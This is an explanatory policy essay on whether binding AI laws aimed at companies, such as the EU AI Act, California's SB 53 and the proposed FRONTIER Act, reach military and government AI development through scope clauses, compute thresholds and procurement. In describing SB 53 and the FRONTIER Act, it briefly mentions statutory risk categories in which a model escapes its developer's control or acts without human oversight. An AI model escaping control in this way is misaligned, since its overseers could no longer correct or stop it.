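# Do Binding AI Rules on Firms Reach State and Military AI Development?

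## Firms, states and the ways governments obtain AI

In the 2020s legislatures began to pass binding laws on the development of advanced AI, most of them aimed at companies. Two prominent examples are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the largest AI developers. Governments also build, commission and buy AI, some of it for armed forces and intelligence agencies, and many AI laws exclude military and national security work. Whether rules on firms still constrain states depends partly on the wording of the laws and partly on how governments obtain their models.

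Suppose three organisations train the same language model, using the same data, design and number of chips. A company trains one copy and sells access to it. A contractor trains another for a defence ministry, which keeps the model to itself. A government laboratory trains the third on its own supercomputer for its weapons scientists. The resulting files would be interchangeable, and a thief who stole any of them could do the same damage.

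A typical AI law covers the company. Whether it covers the contractor depends on the scope clause, the part of a law that says which actors and activities it covers. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity", so it probably excludes the contractor's system along with the ministry. California's SB 53, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places duties on any "person" who trains a large enough model and makes no general exception for defence work. The laboratory is the least likely of the three to have duties. Its purpose excludes it from the EU law, and California's heaviest obligations fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a test that suits businesses but makes little sense for a weapons laboratory.

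A European-style scope clause exempts work done for national security, regardless of who owns the developer. If the same laboratory built a system to manage hospital waiting lists, the Act could apply, because its definition of a "provider" includes public authorities.

### What a training run consumes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators have often used compute instead. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU threshold, in the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, is 10^25 operations, and the law presumes that a model above it has "high impact capabilities".

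In a training run, a developer feeds a model text in small pieces called tokens and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts the next token a little better. Thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) do this arithmetic in parallel for weeks or months. The Swiss model Apertus is a useful example because its developers, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre, published the figures. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives a total of 6.3 × 10^24 operations; the project's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), estimates 6.74 × 10^24. The team estimated that 4,096 chips could do this in about 90 days, including overheads, which is about 8.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed 560 watts per chip, the run would use about 5 gigawatt-hours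 of electricity, a steady draw of 2.3 megawatts.

A developer can also work in the other direction and calculate operations from chip-hours, multiplying them by 3,600 seconds and by the chips' average achieved speed. The developers of EngGPT2, a much smaller model, did this to find out where they stood under European law. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 GPU-hours, a cost of roughly €500,000 and a total of 5.7 × 10^22 operations, which is less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Apertus reached about two thirds of that threshold and a fifteenth of California's. Commercial runs are much larger. The research group Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 74 times the total for Apertus, and estimates that the biggest runs draw more than 100 megawatts.

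Compute is a usable proxy for capability, but the relationship changes over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first known model above 10^26 operations to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the frontier. It may also miss some models at the frontier. Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because it relied more on later stages. California's definition partly addresses this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

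The final run is also only part of the compute a developer uses. The Apertus project received 9 million GPU-hours in total, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), while the logged training runs for the newest version took about 2 million. Epoch AI finds that experiments and abandoned models at AI companies use many times the compute of the final run. A ministry that wanted to build a frontier model would need to budget for all of that compute, not just the number in the statute.

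### Building, commissioning and buying

From here on, "state AI development" means AI that a government builds itself, pays a contractor to build, or adapts from a model it has bought.

Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Illinois, trains its own AI models. Its researchers are developing a family of scientific models on the laboratory's Aurora supercomputer, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's project description, *AuroraGPT*, sets out plans for models from 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. They have completed one model, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text. By the rule of thumb above, that took about 8 × 10^22 operations, roughly a thousandth of California's threshold. Defence researchers also train their own models, on a still smaller scale. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025)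 describes how Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Pentagon, used 256 of its own GPUs to train a 350-million-parameter model on binary code, the machine-readable form of software. Public bodies seldom train much larger models. In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) say they think capital costs and engineering complexity have largely confined such training to the private sector.

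Governments that develop AI "in-house" still rely on private firms. UChicago Argonne LLC, a private company, operates Argonne under a government contract, according to the acknowledgments of *Aurora* (2025). Governments also buy the hardware from firms. When the NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, announced two new supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory, it named Hewlett Packard Enterprise as the builder and Nvidia as the source of the computing platform.

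The clearest recent case of a commissioned model is civilian. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced Genesis-Science-1, the first of a planned series of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* states that Arcee, a private developer, leads the work on the model and that scientists at the national laboratories supply reviewed scientific material. The department calls this a partnership, which may be a looser arrangement than an ordinary procurement contract. Defence ministries are much less likely to announce models they commission for secret work, so public examples are weak evidence of how common such models are.

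Of the ways governments obtain AI, buying is the easiest to observe. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its main portal for AI tools, alongside Google's Gemini, after months of security testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that this version, ChatGPT Mil, keeps the military's data inside its own environment, that OpenAI's models are not trained on the data, and that staff may use it for sensitive but unclassified information. Much of the adaptation therefore concerns where the model runs and who keeps the data.

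In March 2026 The Decoder, relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, described Pentagon discussions about a deeper kind of adaptation, in which AI companies would be allowed to train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models in classified settings could read such material and answer questions about it, but they were not trained on it. The training would take place on copies of the models in a secure data centre, and the Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the data, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. This arrangement falls somewhere between buying a model and commissioning one, because it would start with a firm's general product and produce a set of parameters that the public never sees. It isn't obvious whether a regulator should treat the firm or the Pentagon as the developer.

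### Development, release and use

Legal duties can apply at different stages of a model's development and use. Rules on development apply while someone trains or tests the model, and might require risk assessments or protection against theft. Rules on sale or release apply when the maker first offers the model to others, which European law calls "placing on the market". Rules on use apply to whoever runs the system, and might forbid certain purposes or require a person to approve certain decisions.

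An exemption for military use is narrower than an exemption for any model with a military customer. ChatGPT, for example, is a dual-use model, one that serves both civilian and military purposes. A law can fully exempt the Pentagon's use of it and still hold OpenAI to every duty on training the underlying model and selling it to the public. Most of the argument about indirect effects concerns these duties, which the broader exemption would remove.

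The opposite case, in which a government laboratory trains a powerful model and uses it for years without offering it to anyone, gets less attention. A law that applied only on release would not cover that model, even if the law had no national security exemption. Drafters have noticed the general problem of unreleased models, though they seem to have had companies in mind. The EU AI Act leaves out research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but its definition of "putting into service" includes supply for the maker's own use. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but separately requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally.

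### Which rules bind, and whom

Only some rules on AI are laws. A statute binds because a legislature passed it and someone outside the regulated organisation can enforce it. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

An executive directive is an instruction from a president, prime minister or minister to the officials below. It can move a large bureaucracy quickly. The War Department, as the US administration now calls the Department of Defense, presented its rollout of Gemini to desktops across the military as a response to a presidential mandate. The Genesis Mission, the programme behind Genesis-Science-1, began with an executive order in November 2025. Directives can also impose limits. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of certain autonomous weapons, and it reaches suppliers through procurement terms, as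 the compliance-software vendor Modulos explains in *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*. But the office that issues a directive can usually withdraw it, and a citizen or rival company can seldom go to court to enforce it.

Contract terms bind only the parties who sign them. The conditions on military data in ChatGPT Mil favour the customer, whereas a vendor's usage policy limits what the customer may do with the product. Such limits may not hold when the customer is a state. In February 2026 the US government designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Grogan reads as a refusal to let private usage policies govern national security AI. A contract can also prevail over a statute, as it does where SB 53 strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

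Voluntary pledges are the weakest instrument, though they are often the first to appear. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies take part. California's legislature gave as one reason for SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

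### Four positions

People who agree on these distinctions still disagree about what lawmakers should do. Some would exempt the state, arguing that defence belongs to national governments and answers to international law, which is the reasoning in Recital 24 of the EU AI Act. Others would bind the state too. ECNL, a civil society group, proposed amending the draft Act's scope clause on military and national security uses in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). A third camp would regulate firms and rely on the supplier route, in which rules on a company indirectly affect a government that uses its models, staff or data centres. This camp can point to the Pentagon's dependence on commercial AI, which Bowne (2023) examines in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. A fourth camp opposes binding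 firms alone, fearing that this would slow companies while exempt state projects continued, and so give the lead to the developers that outsiders can see least.

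## What AI laws and bills say about governments and militaries

Each of these positions rests on an assumption about how far current law already applies to the state, which few statutes define in a single sentence. European legislators exempted certain purposes, while American legislators have mostly relied on definitions, describing the regulated party in terms that suit a business or defining the regulated risk to exclude federal conduct.

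### Defence, policing and the word "exclusively"

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems "where and in so far" they are sold, supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Both phrases narrow the exemption. "In so far" allows a system to be partly exempt, so the law can cover software when the police use it but not when the army does. "Exclusively" means that the law covers a product with even one civilian purpose.

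Recital 24 of the EU AI Act explains how the Act's military exemption should work. (Recitals give the reasons for an EU law and guide its interpretation, but they can't override its articles.) If a company builds a program solely for an army to find vehicles in drone footage, neither the company nor the army has duties under the Act. If the army then lends the program to the police to follow a suspect's car, the Act applies, even if the loan lasts only a week, because the recital covers temporary as well as permanent changes of purpose. The police, as the new user, must then make sure that the program complies. That could be difficult, since the company never had to prepare the documentation that the Act requires and the army may have classified whatever exists.

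If the company instead sells the program to both the police and the army from the start, it has to comply with the Act for the whole product, although the army's use remains exempt. If the company designs the program for the police and the army later buys a copy and modifies it, the army's use is still exempt, but the company keeps its duties for the product it put on the market.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, argues that companies supplying both civilian and military customers will have to build at least two versions, one compliant and one not. The recital seems to allow the cheaper option of selling one compliant product to everyone, because nothing in the Act prevents an army from using a compliant system. A separate military version makes sense only if the Act's requirements would make the product worse for military use, or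 if compliance costs more than maintaining a second version.

Systems covered by the Act do not always face heavy duties, either. Most of its demanding requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and Verfassungsblog points out that police forces have many exceptions even for those.

### Models that nobody sells

The sentence containing "exclusively" refers to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product someone builds around it. Model providers have their own duties, which are heavier above the compute threshold. The exemption for military systems does not reduce these duties for a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, even if its customers include many defence ministries.

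Suppose instead that a contractor trains a large model for one defence ministry. The exemption for systems does not mention models, so it does not clearly help the contractor. But the broader opening sentence of Article 2(3) bars the Act from affecting member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. The contractor could rely on that sentence and would probably succeed.

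A ministry that trains a model for its own use has less need of either sentence. Under the Act's definitions, a developer becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. "Putting into service", which includes a developer's own use, applies only to systems. A government could therefore train a model far above the threshold and keep it on its own servers without taking on a model provider's duties. It would need the security exemption only once it built the model into a working system. Companies benefit from the same gap, though Recital 97 narrows it where a company's internal use affects people's rights or is essential to a service it offers to others.

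Article 2(6) of the Act separately exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research and development. A European counterpart to Argonne's AuroraGPT could qualify without any security justification if only scientists used it and its only purpose was science. Article 2(8) generally excludes work done before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The EU AI Act does not apply to an American system that never reaches the EU market if a European army uses its output only for defence. The Act also exempts foreign police and judicial authorities when they use AI under cooperation agreements with the EU or its member states, provided their countries have adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

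### What the EU treaties protect

The Act's deference to member states comes from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each state. Governments have often argued that this exempts anything they do for security from EU law. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has repeatedly rejected that broad reading.

On 6 October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on two disputes over telephone and internet records. *Privacy International* concerned British powers to make telecoms operators hand over bulk data to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French rules that made operators retain their customers' communications data. The governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply, because the purpose was national security. The Court held that it did apply, because the measures imposed duties on private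 firms whose handling of the data EU law already governed. If the agencies had collected the data themselves, without placing obligations on the operators, the EU privacy directive at issue would not have applied. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court also accepted that a state facing a serious threat to national security may order general retention for a limited time.

Verfassungsblog argues that the AI Act's exemption contradicts this case law. The Court confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity, while the Act also exempts private companies. On this view, the Court's reading of the treaties takes precedence over the Act, and a future ruling could narrow the exemption.

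The argument may not succeed. The 2020 rulings interpreted the ePrivacy Directive, which already covered telecoms operators, and the Court decided that Article 4(2) did not remove them from the directive's scope. It did not decide that every EU law must cover firms working on national security. The EU's legislators are free to regulate less than the treaties permit, and the exemption for contractors could be one such choice.

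The rulings' effect on data protection is more certain. EU data protection law also excludes national security, but the Court has limited this exclusion to governments acting alone. If an intelligence agency ordered a telecoms company to analyse customers' calls with an AI system, the company would still have to follow data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, even if the AI Act did not apply. An agency that ran its own model on its own satellite images would have no such duties under EU law. Some state AI projects remain partly subject to EU law because they use data that a firm collected.

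The Court also described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society against seriously destabilising activities, such as terrorism. "Public security", which the AI Act does cover, has almost the same definition elsewhere in EU law. The Court separates the two by the nature and seriousness of the threat. As Verfassungsblog reads the case law, a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while public security concerns general and permanent risks. A developer can hardly apply that test when designing a product, because a face-recognition system, for example, might later be used for either purpose. Civil society groups, including ECNL, fear that governments will use the uncertainty to stretch the exemption to areas such as border management.

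### How California treats federal activity

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage "catastrophic risk", but in AGORA's copy of the statute, the definition of that term excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The term otherwise covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

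This exclusion affects what a company has to assess, but not which companies the law covers. A developer that sells a model to the Pentagon can ignore the risk that the armed forces will lawfully use it in an operation that kills more than 50 people, but must still consider whether the model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The exclusion probably matters most for autonomous weapons, because the definition otherwise includes unsupervised conduct that would be murder if a human committed it.

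The exclusion applies only to "lawful" federal activity, so unlawful federal activity still counts as a source of risk. However, a company would be poorly placed to judge whether a classified operation is legal, and the statute includes no procedure for doing so. Because the exclusion covers only the federal government, a developer still has to consider what a foreign defence ministry or California's own police might do with its model.

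Some of the duties to report incidents do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if the theft of a model's parameters, or the developer's loss of control of a model, results in death or injury. Both duties appear to apply to a copy of a commercial model running in a military data centre.

SB 53's disclosure rules conflict more directly with military secrecy. Delivering the model to the Pentagon would count as deployment unless the main purpose was to develop or evaluate it. Deployment would require the company to publish a transparency report, even if the Pentagon were the only customer. The company may redact the report to protect national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as security allows and keep the unredacted version for five years.

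If the company's federal contract forbids the report altogether, the statute does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with the contract. A clause forbidding the company to reveal that the model exists would presumably override the duty to publish the report. The company would still have to follow its published safety framework, unless the contract conflicted with that too. The Pentagon could therefore use individual contracts to remove particular duties without obtaining a general exemption for its suppliers.

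It is less clear whether the statute covers public bodies themselves, because it does not define the "person" to whom its duties apply. California courts usually presume that such general terms exclude public bodies where including them would interfere with sovereign powers. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), for example, the state's Supreme Court held that school districts were not "persons" under the California False Claims Act. A court would probably read SB 53 the same way. The question could matter in practice because the statute also provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would belong to the University of California if possible.

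Private companies that run government laboratories fit more easily within the word "person". One of them, Lawrence Livermore National Security, manages a nuclear weapons laboratory near San Francisco for the Department of Energy. If it trained a large enough model there, it could meet SB 53's definition of a developer, but constitutional law would probably protect it from the resulting duties.

### Why a state cannot regulate Washington

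The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. From this, the Supreme Court has inferred that states may not regulate the federal government's operations without its consent, a doctrine called intergovernmental immunity. It goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Court stopped Maryland from taxing a bank that Congress had created. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court overturned the conviction of a post office employee who had driven a mail truck without a Maryland licence. Under the same doctrine, a state cannot require a safety report from the Pentagon unless Congress clearly waives the immunity, as it has for some environmental rules.

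Federal contractors receive less protection from state law than the government itself. Under the test that emerged from *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), a state law is invalid if it regulates the federal government directly, or discriminates against it or those it deals with. Courts usually uphold neutral rules on suppliers, even when they raise the government's costs. But in *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a workers' compensation law that singled out federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site. SB 53 does not single out federal contractors, so a developer could not escape it merely because it had a contract with the Pentagon.

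The position changes when a contractor runs the government's own facility. *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) concerned a government-owned nuclear plant in Ohio. The Court accepted that a federal facility carrying out a federal function is immune from direct state regulation, even if a private company operates it, unless Congress clearly authorises the regulation. Livermore's operator could rely on that principle, but OpenAI could not do so when training a commercial model in a data centre it rents.

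New York and Illinois face the same constitutional limit. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their laws with California's because all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the laws are similar because the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that matched existing company practice became law. Legislators who start from industry practice will tend to describe the regulated party as a company, which may explain why the American statutes fit public bodies awkwardly.

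### The FRONTIER Act

Congress does not face this obstacle and could impose duties on federal agencies by statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) does not do so, but it also does not exempt agencies, contractors or classified work by name. It uses the same compute threshold as SB 53 and a similar definition of catastrophic risk, which also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists this exclusion alongside those for publicly accessible information and for harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

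The bill defines a frontier developer as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce". A federal laboratory that trains a model on its own supercomputer, for its own scientists, does not obviously fit that definition. It fits the higher tiers even less well, because they have revenue thresholds and agencies are funded mainly by congressional appropriations, which are not revenue in the usual sense. A "large" developer must have gross revenues above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and a "very large" one must have revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion.

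However, a contractor's fees count as revenue, so a company that built models only for the Pentagon could reach the large tier and would then have to publish a safety framework covering each of its frontier models. The bill has no equivalent of SB 53's rule that a conflicting federal contract prevails, so on paper it would bind a defence contractor more firmly than California's statute does.

It accommodates classified work differently. A developer that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for national security reasons may postpone the public transparency report until it first supplies the model without such obligations. But it must send the report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security no later than the confidential delivery. A civilian official would therefore learn of a secret military model that the public might not hear about for years, if ever. SB 53 has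 no similar provision for telling a regulator about a model while keeping it from the public.

The clauses on outside inspection are less well suited to secret work. Large developers would need an annual audit, but could restrict auditors to protect national security, for example by making them read documents on site. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The U.S. House of Representatives text allows restrictions on these assessors to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but does not mention national security as a reason, although the public version of their reports may omit national security material. It also does not specify whether assessors need security clearances. The bill could therefore require a company with models on classified networks to give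 assessors access that secrecy law forbids.

The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending a developer's training, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The Pentagon's own lawful use of a model could not justify an order, because the bill's definition of risk excludes lawful federal activity. But the Secretary could issue an order because the model might escape its developer's control, and that might halt work on a model the Pentagon was waiting for. The Secretary could spare a military customer by limiting the order to particular users or purposes, but the bill does not require this.

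One clause would directly constrain the executive branch by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause limits how the government regulates companies and does not restrict the government's own AI projects.

The bill would also displace most of what the states have done by barring them from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still set rules for AI that their own governments buy or use.

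FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the bill's predecessor, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards. The narrower bill reached the House on 23 July 2026 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to two committees the same day and lists no further action by early September.

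### Senate drafts and Anthropic's bill

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill, which in early September 2026 they hoped to introduce within days (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). According to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court.

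The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could check how the draft treated agencies, contractors or classified work. The reported terms suggest that a power to block releases would not apply to a model that a government laboratory trained but did not release, whatever the draft said about national security.

By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could introduce anything before the November election. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

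Companies have also proposed AI rules. Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June, written mainly for the federal government, and circulated a bill in Congress that became public in October. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the bill would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act first, and courts could review a final order afterwards. Both proposals deal with the government's power over companies' models, not with oversight of its own.

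### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

The executive branch has meanwhile set up a review without a statute. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told officials to develop a framework for examining frontier models before release. The leading companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting in August. The administration does not plan to publish it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

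A developer may volunteer a model for up to 30 days of government review before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using a benchmarking process that may be classified. During the review, the government reportedly holds the model in a high-security environment and limits access even for the company's employees. This is an unusually strong restriction on a company's internal use of its model, but it applies only if the company agrees to it.

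The arrangement lets government officials closely examine companies' models but creates no matching duty for models the government builds. It also appears to leave out open-weight models. If so, it would not cover Genesis-Science-1, even though a federal department is behind that model. Nolan quotes Trahan's objection that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The FRONTIER Act would move oversight of companies to such an agency but would not move oversight of federal laboratories.

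### A treaty that starts with the state

In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI. Its main duties concern public authorities and the private actors that work for them. For other private actors, each state that joins can either apply the convention's obligations or take other suitable measures.

The convention binds states most firmly in their civilian work, because Article 3 excludes matters of national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect national security interests, as long as those activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. Verfassungsblog finds the national security exception hard to justify, because the older European Convention on Human Rights has no such general exclusion. A European government that violated someone's rights with a secret AI system could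 still be liable under that older treaty, but this liability would arise after the violation and would not oblige a defence ministry to test a model before using it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European Union's approach. It exempts AI that serves solely defence or national security purposes and leaves it to a presidential decree to specify which AI qualifies. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI have no defence exemption, but they reach a similar result because they cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop and use the technology without offering such a service. The measures therefore do not apply to a military laboratory or a company that uses its model only internally.

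### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who has duties | What it leaves out | Development or only release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers, deployers and others, including public authorities | Systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes; AI solely for scientific research | Mainly release and, for systems, first use; earlier development is outside, except real-world testing |
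| California SB 53 | A "person" who trains a model above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Risk from lawful federal activity; duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract | Both, including internal use by large developers |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An "entity" in commerce that trains a model above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties at higher revenue and spending | Risk from lawful federal activity | Both; emergency orders could stop development |
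| Executive Order 14409 framework | Nobody by law; companies volunteer | Open-weight models, according to reports | Review of up to 30 days before release |
| Council of Europe convention | States that join, chiefly for their public authorities | National defence; national security activities, at each state's choice | Mainly use; most research before use is outside |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses | AI solely for defence or national security | Both |
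| China's generative AI measures | Providers of services to the public | Development and use without a public service | Public services only |

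## The case for leaving national security AI outside rules for firms

Governments asked for many of these exemptions, and the best-documented example of how they got one is the EU AI Act. Supporters make four arguments: that defence is a sovereign function with its own democratic controls, that disclosure would help adversaries, that other law already covers military AI, and that rules written for commercial products are poorly suited to weapons and espionage.

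### How the EU exemption came about

The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, exempted only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". According to ECNL, Slovenia added national security later that year, while it chaired the Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws. Verfassungsblog describes how governments had already responded to the Court of Justice's 2020 rulings on communications data by seeking a similar security exception, for private firms as well as public agencies, in a proposed regulation on electronic privacy.

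France pressed hardest for the exemption. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) draw on more than 100 internal documents in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. According to minutes they obtained, the French representative told other ambassadors in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France at a later meeting. That December, the Council unanimously adopted a joint position that dropped the word "exclusively" and exempted AI for any military, defence or national security activity, whoever carried it out.

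The European Parliament, which had to agree the text with the Council, did not want that wording. ECNL and seven other civil society organisations, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, wanted a much narrower exemption. They proposed limiting the military exemption to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy and making any national security exemption subject to existing EU law.

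By September 2023 Spain chaired the Council and was seeking a compromise. In a note dated 25 September, published as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), Spain asked the other governments to consider a "minor alignment" with the wording of the Data Act, another recent EU law. Talks in early October did not settle the matter, and on 24 November the Council circulated a second Spanish note under the same title. Spain agreed with the other governments that it was "imperative" to spell out the exception, but reported that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" on the Council's wording. It proposed splitting the text into one part protecting member states' powers over "public security or national security" and another excluding AI systems for military and defence activities. Including public security mattered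 because the term covers much ordinary policing.

The last round of talks began on 6 December. Eunews (2023) reported that after 22 hours the main obstacle was the dispute over safeguards on surveillance. Henning's *The Member States’ Wish List* published the text that the Council put forward during the talks. This text no longer mentioned public security. It protected states' powers over national security but excluded AI systems only if they served military or defence purposes. eucrim's *AI Act* describes the deal announced on 9 December in the same way. The final Act also excludes systems for national security, so the exemption seems to have widened again while experts were turning the political deal into legal text.

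Governments got most of what they wanted, including an exemption for their contractors. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," a source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues. Parliament's resistance probably explains why the word "exclusively" was restored to the exemption and public security was left out of it. The civil society groups got neither of their main amendments.

### Sovereignty and democratic control

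The argument from sovereignty holds that defending the country is a state's most basic job. In a democracy, elected ministers direct the armed forces and intelligence services, parliament votes on their budgets, and courts can hear complaints against them. A regulator with the power to forbid an AI system would take part of that job away from people voters can remove. The EU treaties are also a legal obstacle, because they leave national security to each member state. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify thinks "constitutional and sovereignty constraints" prevent the EU from overseeing military AI centrally, the way the Pentagon does.

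ECNL answers that the AI Act would not have set anyone's security policy. It describes the Act's requirements as very basic: systems should be accurate, robust and secure, and work as specified. A government could meet them and still decide what to use the systems for. Defenders of the exemption can reply that restricting a tool also restricts policy when the tool has no substitute. For example, an intelligence service that has to wait for an assessment before using a translation model may miss messages it wanted to read.

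The bigger problem with the sovereignty argument is that it addresses only who should make the rules, not whether there should be any. It gives the EU a reason not to regulate the French army, and California a reason not to regulate the Pentagon, but it doesn't justify the French parliament or the US Congress in exempting their own defence ministries from AI rules. Legislators who do so are relying on a different claim, that the existing controls on the ministry are good enough.

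Whether existing safeguards are good enough depends on how internal and external oversight work in practice. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that he expects the EU exemption to have little practical effect, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the ethics and law of AI in Brussels, replied that oversight usually begins only after a violation. That delay matters more if a model could do serious damage before anyone officially uses it.

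### How far "national security" stretches

If each government is responsible for its own security, it also decides, at least at first, what counts as security. ECNL's example is Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group nominally supplied for national security. Governments allegedly also used and abused it in ordinary law enforcement. ECNL also doubts that developers will distinguish a system for investigating drug gangs from one for investigating bomb threats.

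A more recent case is Hungary, which criminalised participation in Pride events in 2025 and used facial recognition against protesters, according to Tech Policy Press' *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability*. Civil society groups asked the European Commission to act against Hungary for breaching the AI Act. The government had not invoked the national security exemption at that point, so the case shows why critics expect the exemption to be abused but is not an example of that abuse.

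Police and border agencies have often not needed to stretch the exemption, because they obtained their own concessions. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* lists several, including a complete exemption until 2030 for the EU's large databases. It also quotes an internal document in which a group of senior police officers took credit for "important changes" in the Council's position.

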